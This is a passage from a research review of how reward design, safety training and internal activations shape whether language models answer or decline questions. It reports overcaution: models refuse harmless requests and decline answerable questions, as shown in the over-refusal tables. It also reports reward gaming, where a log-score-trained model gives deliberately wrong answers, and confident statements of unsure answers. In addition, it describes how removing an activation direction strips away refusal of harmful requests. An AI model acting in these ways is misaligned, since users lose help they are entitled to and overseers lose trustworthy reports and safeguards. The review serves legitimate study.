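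This explanation fits the results for Llama with retrieved documents, because that model began with more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG. It fits Qwen2.5 7B without documents less well. That model began with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, so answering would have lost points on average if the training questions were like the test questions. After TruthRL it got 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong, which means it declined about two-thirds of the questions but still answered the rest. In Che and colleagues' theory, the collapse requires this starting condition, but these results and those of Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the condition often isn't enough to cause it.

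The model in Che and colleagues' experiment had to choose whether to decline with its first symbol, before it had worked on the question, which may have made a collapse more likely. They have not tested replies in which a model can decline at any point. But reasoning before the decision is not enough to prevent a collapse, since the models in the grade-school and puzzle experiments could reason first and decline at the end, and they still stopped answering at the highest penalties.

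Che and colleagues also considered the many models with negative scores on *AA-Omniscience*. If those models decline whenever their confidence falls below a sharp cut-off, training them on questions like the benchmark's at λ = 1 would at first push them to decline more. This does not show where the training would end, and a developer could choose easier questions or a smaller penalty.

The language models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most questions had short answers that a program or another model could check. Only Che and colleagues' study had both a collapse and repeated forced answers after training, and its models all came from the Qwen2.5 family. Larger models may separate easy questions from hard ones well enough to avoid a collapse, or improve fast enough to escape it. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that developers of the leading reasoning models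 have not documented their reward functions, so outsiders can't tell how heavily those models' training penalises wrong answers.

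## Training designs meant to keep hard questions answered

A fixed penalty for wrong answers is the same for every question, and in Che and colleagues' training runs the hard questions led the model to decline easy ones too. Some researchers have tried varying the reward with the question's difficulty, or rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately instead of declining. Others let the model answer everything and use a separate program to decide which answers people see.

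### Paying for "I don't know" by difficulty

TruthRL gives 0 points for declining, whether the model nearly always gets the question right or never does. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make the value of declining depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. If a share p̂ of the attempts that give an answer are right, declining is worth

1 − 2p̂.

That is 1 point if every answer was wrong, 0 if half were right and −1 if all were right.

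Putting this value directly into the reward would reduce the credit for right answers, because GRPO credits each attempt relative to its group's average. Suppose a group of eight attempts has five wrong answers, two right ones and one "I don't know". Under TruthRL's reward, each right answer gets a credit of +1.60. If declining earned 0.43 points (1 − 2 × 2/7), the group's average would rise and the credit for a right answer would fall to +1.48, so the model would learn less from its rare successes on a hard question. TIAR therefore calculates the credits with TruthRL's reward, then adds 1 − 2p̂ only to the credit for declining. In this group, that credit rises from +0.44 to +0.87, while the credit for a right answer stays at +1.60.

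TIAR keeps TruthRL's 50% confidence threshold, because answering earns an average credit of 2p̂ − 1, which is less than the 1 − 2p̂ for declining whenever p̂ is below one half. It changes how strongly training favors answering or declining on either side of that threshold. A model that declines a question it usually gets right receives a stronger correction, but only if at least one attempt in the group gives an answer. If the model declines in all eight attempts, p̂ can't be calculated and every credit is zero, so TIAR could not reverse a complete collapse into declining.

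TIAR performed about the same as TruthRL in tests. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on *AbstentionBench*. With Llama, TIAR's F-score for abstention, which combines precision and recall, beat TruthRL's on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would give. Average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for TruthRL. Each result comes from a single training run, and scores dropped when they weighted the correction by 0.3 but not by 0.5 or 1, which suggests that chance differences between runs matter. They also did not force the models to answer the questions the models had declined.

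Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, designed a method called AWA-RL for search agents, models that look things up in several steps before they answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and declining starts from a base value of

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ.

Here p is the model's success rate on that question, estimated before this training from a version of the model that always answers. The floor of 0.05 keeps the model from earning a full point when it declines a question it has never solved. γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, declining a question that the model gets right half the time earns 0.5 points, and the confidence threshold is 50%. With γ = 0.2, declining the same question earns only 0.13 points, and the threshold falls to about 25%, the value of p at which p = 1 − p^0.2.

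A second term corrects for excess declining by comparing how often the model declines across a batch of questions with the rate that the base values imply. The points for declining fall if the model declines more often than that, reaching −1 if it declines every question, and rise if it declines less often, reaching 1 if it never declines. Because the correction depends on the whole batch, a model that hardly ever declines can earn almost a full point by declining an easy question.

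The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of questions that take several steps to answer. The model had first learned to search from 5,000 worked examples. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all questions.

| Points for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 21.5 |
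| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 25.0 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 | 29.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 29.9 |

At γ = 0.2, the model lost 2.3 right answers per 100 questions and avoided almost 16 wrong ones. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it made about as many errors but lost four more right answers. At the more cautious settings, AWA-RL's advantage over a fixed reward almost disappears. Zhang, Fan and colleagues recommend γ = 0.2 because it does best on the lenient F-score that SimpleQA also uses. At λ = 1, γ = 1 scores higher.

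AWA-RL made a bigger difference when the model had not learned to search first. With no reward for declining, the model got 49% of questions right. With a fixed reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% of them. At that reward, declining scores better than answering only when the chance of being right is below 5%, so the model probably began declining almost everything before it had learned to search well enough to score higher by answering. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, it declined 25% and got 46% right.

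### Penalising "I don't know" on answerable questions

Developers who mix unanswerable questions into training know which questions have answers, so they can penalize the model for declining those. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B in *Abstain-R1*. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. On an answerable question, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scored 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explained what was missing.

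Suppose the model thinks a question has a chance u of being unanswerable, and would otherwise get it right with probability p. If k is the penalty for declining an answerable question, and the model can explain what is missing, declining is better when

u > (p + k)/(1 + p + k).

For a question with p = 0.5, the model should decline above u = 33% if there is no penalty and above 60% if the penalty is 1. With that penalty, a model that is certain a question has an answer but has no idea what it is earns 0 for guessing and loses a point for honestly saying "I don't know". The reward therefore teaches the model to decline questions that nobody could answer, but it also has the unwelcome effect of teaching it to guess at answerable questions when it doesn't know the answer.

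Liang and colleagues compared three penalties on a test set of about 2,900 questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
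| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Training with a penalty of 1 instead of none lowered the share of answerable questions the model declined by 15.8 percentage points and raised the share it got right by 11.1 points. So about seven in ten of the extra answers were right, which suggests the model trained without a penalty was declining many questions it could have answered correctly.

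Some of that loss remains even with the penalty. The version trained without unanswerable questions declined almost nothing. Compared with the version with a penalty of 1, it got 10.3 percentage points more of the answerable questions right and 9.6 points more wrong. Declining therefore removed about as many right answers as wrong ones on answerable questions. In return, the version with the penalty declined 68% of unanswerable questions, while the other declined 4%. The versions were trained separately, so comparing them only approximates a forced-answer test.

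### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Instead of learning to decline, a model can always answer and state its confidence, as in the repair that Che and colleagues propose. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward of this kind, called RLCR:

y − (y − c)²,

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1 point, a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81. Stating the true chance of being right, p, again pays best, and it earns p² on average.

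The average reward is p², where p is the model's chance of answering correctly, so the same increase in p raises the reward less on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising p from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 points, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for right answers alone would add 0.10 in both cases. Che and colleagues propose giving correctness twice the weight, which brings the two gains to 0.13 and 0.27.

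Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic score can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt. An honest model whose chance of being right is below about 65% gets a negative average reward, but it can get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy prediction task where one possible answer was always invalid. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer nearly every time, with a perfect calibration error of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0. The model trained with the squared score reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty can't exceed 1 point, whereas the logarithmic one has no limit. Some newer rewards don't give models an incentive to state the true probability at all, according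 to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026).

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same squared reward from the decision to decline. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and declining 2t − 1, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A program shows the model's answer if its confidence c is at least t and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know". If every threshold t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a right answer earns 2c − c² on average and a wrong one −c². Both equal y − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold, and each user can pick one afterwards.

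They also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a logarithmic reward with a limit on how extreme the stated confidence can be. A deliberately wrong answer at the lowest confidence gets a reward of 0, and an honest attempt with any better chance of being right gets more, so the collapse in the toy task no longer maximizes reward.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. After training for right answers alone, the model got 36% right, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79. With the squared reward, accuracy rose to 40% and the AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold of 50%, the model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 78% of the problems, up from 39%.

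Their definition of good behaviour limits over-declining. Among the questions a model declines at threshold t, the share it would have got right must be below t. This is easy to check because the model has already written the withheld answers. The model trained with the squared reward nearly met the limit on BeyondAIME. The original Qwen3-4B and the leading models in the comparison declined too much at fairly low thresholds. Because the limit applies to an average, a model can meet it and still decline some questions it almost always gets right.

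### Telling one model which threshold to use

Wu and colleagues first tried putting the confidence threshold in the prompt and training the model to decline by itself, which would be simpler than having an outside program apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence. They picked a random threshold t for each training question and took off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. But the model declined about as often whatever threshold the prompt stated, and it declined too often even at a threshold of 0. They blamed the noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

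He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As with a fixed penalty, this step can cancel out the size of the penalty. The size affects the credits only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" together, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

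Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the 9-point penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.9 can outweigh everything else in the batch. They therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. At t = 0.9, this shrinks the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1 and the penalty for a wrong one from 9 to 0.9. The threshold stays the same because all the rewards change in proportion.

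Across eight sets of questions, Qwen3-4B trained with RLEC declined about 19% at a stated threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, it gave roughly 55 right and 26 wrong answers at the low threshold, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one. Losing 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is very harmful. At a threshold of 0, where the model has to answer, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be right. A person who suspects that the model is withholding an answer can therefore lower the threshold and ask again.

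Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with Qwen3-14B, although they didn't divide by the standard deviation either. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only 2 percentage points. Coverage fell about as much in a control model whose training reward ignored the threshold. Their reward was RLEC's with b fixed at 1, and He and colleagues found that models trained with this version barely learn to tell thresholds apart. If every attempt in a group gives an answer, changing the threshold changes each reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes that change. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions, compared with RLEC's 30,000.

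Stating the threshold in the prompt is more convenient than applying it to stated confidence, but it doesn't clearly lead to better choices. In a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, RLEC and RLCR had about the same risk at equal coverage, though RLEC followed high thresholds more closely. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so a program could not apply a finer threshold.

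### Leaving the decision to a separate program

Zhang and colleagues compared methods with each method answering the same share of questions, and they argue that a model doesn't need to learn to decline. They train it only for accuracy, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and then withhold the answers that a separate confidence estimate ranks lowest. Their best estimate came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer the model has just written is correct.

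The tests covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. At equal coverage, the separate-decision method had an 8.1-point advantage over R-Tuning. Its average risk was also 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method. The advantage over TruthRL came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, risk was 0.3 points higher on average. When both methods answered half of the questions in Natural Questions, 37% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong with TruthRL and 33% with the separate-decision method, a difference of about 20 more right answers per 1,000 questions.

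To find out what TruthRL had learned, researchers compared it with its starting model, using semantic entropy to decide which of the starting model's answers to withhold. Semantic entropy measures how much meaning varies across answers to the same question, in this case ten additional samples. On average, the starting model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those withheld by semantic entropy. Both methods therefore gave up right answers on 15–16% of the questions they left unanswered. TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline, and its lower risk came from answering more accurately.

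Coverage is also easier to adjust when the decision is separate, because a developer can move the cut-off without retraining the model. With TruthRL, even retraining with a different reward for declining hardly changes coverage. When declining earned −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In another series of runs, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost everything when declining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. Its coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little as the reward rose further. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would explain this pattern, because in a group with only wrong answers and "I don't know", declining gets as much credit for a 0.1-point advantage as for a larger one.

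Terven and colleagues trained a more elaborate judge of answers, a small add-on to Qwen3-14B that predicts which of the model's answers are correct. They trained it on four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. They then compared it with the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, after correcting both estimates on 500 more questions. With the add-on, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. That works out to about 26 right answers per 100 questions instead of 16, with no increase in wrong ones.

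Most of the extra answers appeared at the 85% threshold, where the original estimate had released only two answers across 2,000 questions. But the selector must still have withheld at least 19 right answers per 100 questions, since the original estimate without the correction released about 46 per 100 from the same pool. Some of this withholding is justified at these thresholds, because the model may have had little more than an even chance of getting many of those questions right.

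### Separate thresholds for wrong answers and unanswerable questions

All of these confidence estimates measure how likely an answer is to be right. But a model can be confident about a question that has no answer, and a single threshold high enough to block such replies also blocks many right answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) uses one score for whether the question can be answered and another for the model's confidence in its answer. The system replies only if each score passes its own threshold.

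He tested this on questions that were half answerable and half not. The system could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and show at most half of the model's wrong answers, and it had to meet both limits on questions he had not used to set the thresholds. With Llama 3.1 8B, the test contained only 16 right answers. Two thresholds kept 12 of them, and a single confidence threshold kept 5. A learned combination of both scores kept 13, but it doesn't control the two kinds of error separately. With Qwen2.5-14B, two thresholds kept 8 of 17 right answers, and no other method that met both limits kept more.

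The benefit also depends on recognising unanswerable questions, which was fairly easy in this test. A classifier using only the words in the question separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise, its AUROC was only 0.59, while the best of Wagner's internal scores reached 0.78.

Telling a model to look for false premises can make it object to questions that have none. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the false premises in the Reddit questions, but also to 57% of the questions with nothing wrong. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that an internal score marked as doubtful, the model objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the questions with nothing wrong.

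### Costs and failures on new questions

Designs that depend on a question's difficulty have to estimate it by sampling answers from the model. TIAR uses the attempts that GRPO makes anyway, although eight attempts give only a rough success rate. AWA-RL needs an extra pass over all the training questions, and its estimates become outdated as the model improves, as labels do in supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Fan and colleagues add that models tend to do worse on questions about minority cultures and less widely used languages. Rewarding a model more for declining harder questions could make it decline these most often.

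Using a separate step to decide whether the model should answer moves some of the work from training to use. Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers to every question. A probe adds very little work once it has been fitted, but fitting it requires answers marked right or wrong, and developers have to refit it after further training. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training often weakened the confidence signals in Llama's own output, while a refitted probe remained fairly reliable. Terven and colleagues spent 24 hours on twelve reinforcement-learning runs and 2 hours on three runs of the selector. Comparisons of the reinforcement-learning runs were inconclusive.

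Confidence learned on one kind of question is often unreliable on another. The model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics got only 6% of SimpleQA right. Training made its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, but its confidence was far too high overall. With a threshold of 50%, it would have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly. RLEC was also overconfident on *SimpleQA Verified*, where the share of right answers averaged 37 to 38 percentage points below the stated threshold.

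The selector also did not transfer fully to a new dataset. Terven and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions with the settings they had fitted on TriviaQA, and 43% of the answers it released were marked wrong. Its average score was lower than that of a system that declines every question, although it was better than the original estimate at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A developer might only need to reset the cut-off using some questions of the new kind, but would have to know that the questions had changed.

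A system can learn to withhold correct answers if its training labels mark them as wrong. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed wording. They reviewed 150 replies from the two test sets, chosen to include doubtful cases, and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were correct. The selector was trained on labels made in the same way, so it may have learned to withhold correct answers whose wording was not on the list.

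## Whether safety training spreads to harmless hard questions

The training methods described so far are meant to change how a model responds when it is uncertain. Safety training is meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests, but it also repeatedly trains the model to withhold answers. This behavior could spread to questions that are harmless but difficult.

### How refusal training overshoots

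The simplest method of safety training is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the model learns to judge the user's intent and then either helps fully or not at all. OpenAI trained its o3 model this way. o3 gave full specifications when it was asked, in the style of an engineering problem, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite firework material from 25 metres away. It refused a request for much the same figures that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

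A model that can't be sure of the user's intent has to refuse some harmless requests. Suppose helping with a harmful request costs k points, refusing a harmless one costs 1 point, and a request has a chance q of being harmful. Refusing is better when

q > 1/(1 + k).

If k is 9, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even though about nine in ten requests just above that threshold are harmless. This rule does not depend on how difficult the question is.

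Models also refuse harmless requests because of alarming words in them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced much of this to the stock sentence that opens most refusals. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the replies in the safety examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. XSTest-Safe contains harmless requests that look harmful, and AdvBench contains harmful ones. MMLU contains exam questions and GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, both used in earlier experiments.

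| Safety replies in training | XSTest-Safe answered | AdvBench answered | MMLU right | GSM8K right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 39 | 2 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Refusal sentence only | 48 | 3 | 50.7 | 56.0 |
| Reason only | 71 | 2 | 46.5 | 57.0 |

The model trained on both reasons and a refusal sentence refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on reasons alone explained it but still gave no help with blowing up a house. Training on reasons that named the specific danger raised the share of harmless XSTest-Safe requests answered to 80%. Leaving out the refusal sentence slightly increased the share of harmful requests answered in a second set, from 2% to 6%.

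Developers can also reward a model for answering harmless requests. The reward in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a general helpfulness score with a judge's verdict on whether the reply is a refusal. The judge's instructions include a five-step severity scale that counts hedging as a soft refusal. Training with such a judge on difficult questions might remove honest hedges along with needless refusals.

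### Over-refusal rates in older and newer models

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. The two best-known tests for it, XSTest and OR-Bench, date from 2024. XSTest pairs harmless requests with harmful ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench collects harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Models that refused more harmless requests were no better at resisting harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03).

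In August 2026, Jordan gave six commercial models harmless prompts from these and newer tests (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. A refusal counted only if two judge models agreed on it.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
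| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest no longer distinguishes between these models, but tests with more deceptive prompts do. The figures leave out requests blocked by a separate safety program called a classifier. Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Counting stock refusal phrases would also be misleading, because GPT-5 mini often opens with one and then answers.

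Developers report much lower rates on their own tests, where the harmless requests look less like harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports an over-refusal rate of 0.09% for the model alone and 0.47% with the instructions it receives in Anthropic's chat app. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*. Over-refusal remains common in some models that take spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports a rate of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni.

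The requests in these tests are hard because they look dangerous, not because the answers are difficult to find, so the tests can't show whether a model has become more reluctant to answer difficult questions about subjects like history or geometry.

### Looking for an effect on difficult questions

To test whether safety training makes a model decline harmless hard questions, a researcher would need versions of the same model from before and after that training. The researcher would ask the earlier version a large set of harmless questions, ten times each, and keep those it usually got right, including some that were difficult for it. Both versions would then take a forced-answer test on these questions. Safety training would have caused over-declining if the later version declined more of them but still got them right when forced to answer. A third version, given the same amount of extra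 training on harmless examples, would show whether any further fine-tuning has this effect.

No published study appears to have made this comparison, but the exam scores in Kim and Kim's experiment offer some indirect evidence. If refusing spread to difficult questions, the models that over-refused most should have lost the most right answers. Llama trained on refusal sentences and reasons scored 5.8 points higher on MMLU than Llama trained on reasons alone, while Mistral 7B scored 4.3 points lower with both than with reasons alone. Averaged over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the scores of the two versions of each model differed by less than a point. A large effect therefore looks unlikely, at least with 256 safety examples. However, all the versions had some safety training, and the scores don't separate declined questions from wrong answers.

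Son and colleagues trained three models both to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer, and found signs that safety training might also affect harmless questions. The models lost many right answers on factual questions when safety training came first, but kept them when it came second. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training can suppress answers broadly if training to decline follows it. It may also be that the last stage has the strongest influence, in which case the lost answers came from training the models to say "I don't know". Testing the models with only that training would help to tell the two explanations apart.

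The Anthropic report also says that in a surprising number of cases, Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of. Its safety training therefore did not make it decline whenever it was unsure.

### Separate directions for declining and refusing

Safety training could affect whether models decline harmless hard questions if declining them and refusing harmful requests depend on the same internal signals. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested this in five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In each of its layers, a model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a direction, meaning a fixed change to those numbers, that makes the model decline.

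The researchers used three sets of about 500 questions each. The unanswerable questions asked about facts missing from a passage, posed mathematics problems with no solution, or rested on false premises. For each set, the researchers subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. This gave three directions, which they scaled to the same length. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding shared patterns, to find the single direction that best fits all three.

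To test this direction, they added it to the activations in one layer while the model responded to answerable trivia questions, and subtracted it while the model responded to unanswerable questions. They used only trivia questions that each model had originally answered and unanswerable questions that it had originally declined, so without any change a model would decline 0% of the trivia questions and 100% of the unanswerable ones. As a control, they used a random direction of the same strength. The table shows the percentage of questions each model declined.

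| Model | Trivia, direction added | Trivia, random | Unanswerable, direction subtracted | Unanswerable, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 6 | 10 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91 | 13 | 22 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93 | 1 | 19 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 6 | 7 | 80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 0 | 19 | 82 |

The direction clearly affects declining, but these figures don't measure over-declining, because Lim and colleagues didn't check whether the original trivia answers were right. Their count also includes replies that dispute a question and then answer it. Such replies made up most of the count for Qwen3.5 on the three original question sets. Some replies were hallucinations. For example, when asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the altered Llama replied that there was no record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra.

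Lim and colleagues found a second direction, for refusing, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. In the three main models, its similarity to the declining direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, where 1 means identical. On trivia questions, adding the refusal direction produced replies about safety or rules, such as "I can't provide information on that," at least 96% of the time. Adding the declining direction mostly produced replies about missing information or false premises.

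Yet when Lim and colleagues subtracted the declining direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests stopped refusing 72% to 100% of them. The share of replies with harmful content, at most 3% before, rose to 84% in Llama, 36% in Qwen3.5 and 94% in Gemma 3. Removing the declining direction's overlap with the refusal direction weakened the effect in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 but hardly changed it in Llama. A developer who edits a model's activations to make it decline less may therefore also weaken its refusal of harmful requests.

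Safety training could spread to harmless hard questions if learning to refuse requests also made models more likely to decline questions. Son and colleagues' classifiers give some reason to expect this. A classifier trained to recognise requests that models refuse could also tell questions they decline from matched answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on declined questions were only 58% to 63% accurate at recognising refused requests. But the declined questions were about invented or unsupported things, so the results may not apply to difficult questions that have answers. Changing activations is also much less targeted than training. Adding the declining direction made models hold back even in ordinary conversation, so it may represent a general reluctance to answer.

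### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI began to replace refusal training with what it calls safe completions. The model learns to give as much help as its safety rules allow, which may be a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, or a refusal with a reason and an alternative. In reinforcement learning, each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a general answer scores 1 and 0.6, and detailed dangerous instructions score 0 and 1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the general answer wins. A refusal can score well too if it explains the problem and offers a useful alternative.

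Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse unsafe requests with one trained to give safe completions. The models differed only in their safety training, and were tested on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. An automatic grader rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4. The safe-completion model scored slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous requests and more than one point higher on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests may come from warnings and alternatives, because a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2. Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

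The helpfulness scores don't show whether a partial answer left out a detail because it was dangerous or because the model didn't know it. OpenAI switched to safe completions in GPT-5, yet gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than the older o4-mini. Refusal training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the increase, although much else in the training also changed.

### Medicine and law

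Caution about harm and doubt about facts are hardest to tell apart in medicine and law, where both can lead a model to recommend a professional. If a model won't tell a parent how much of a medicine to give a child, it may not have learned the dose, may need the child's weight, or may have learned to avoid giving doses. Lim and colleagues sorted replies using lists of phrases and checked for safety phrases first, so "I'm sorry, I can't answer that without knowing the child's weight" would count as a safety refusal. A researcher could learn more by supplying the weight, then asking for the same fact as an exam question.

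Sometimes a separate safety classifier, rather than the model, blocks a request, as can happen with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In a small undated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless MMLU questions. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 8 of 15 on college medicine and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, which ran without these blocks, answered all 120. The blocks evidently depended on topic rather than difficulty. They are less common in everyday use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back on Opus 4.8. Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so these rates may no longer hold.

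There seem to be no comparable measurements for legal questions. The nearest case is a set of 60 questions in which Jordan asked Opus 5 for unflattering opinions about real institutions, such as which British funeral provider is least honest with bereaved families. A careful lawyer might avoid that question for fear of a defamation claim, but two AI coders judged that Opus 5 gave lack of knowledge as its reason for holding back in 53 of the 60. It named an institution in 29% of attempts when asked directly, and in 66% when the user had first asked it to rank every such institution. The longer conversation gave it no new facts about the institutions, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain why it held back.

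## What inside the model decides whether to answer

Some researchers have looked inside models for the signals that lead to declining, and changed those signals to see whether the reply changes too.

### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features made a given next word more or less likely, and checked the result by turning features up or down.

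This model declines by default. Features that are active in any chat between a person and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. The model answers only when something else suppresses that group.

When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known names and known answers. These general features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers turned down the known-answer features, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead.

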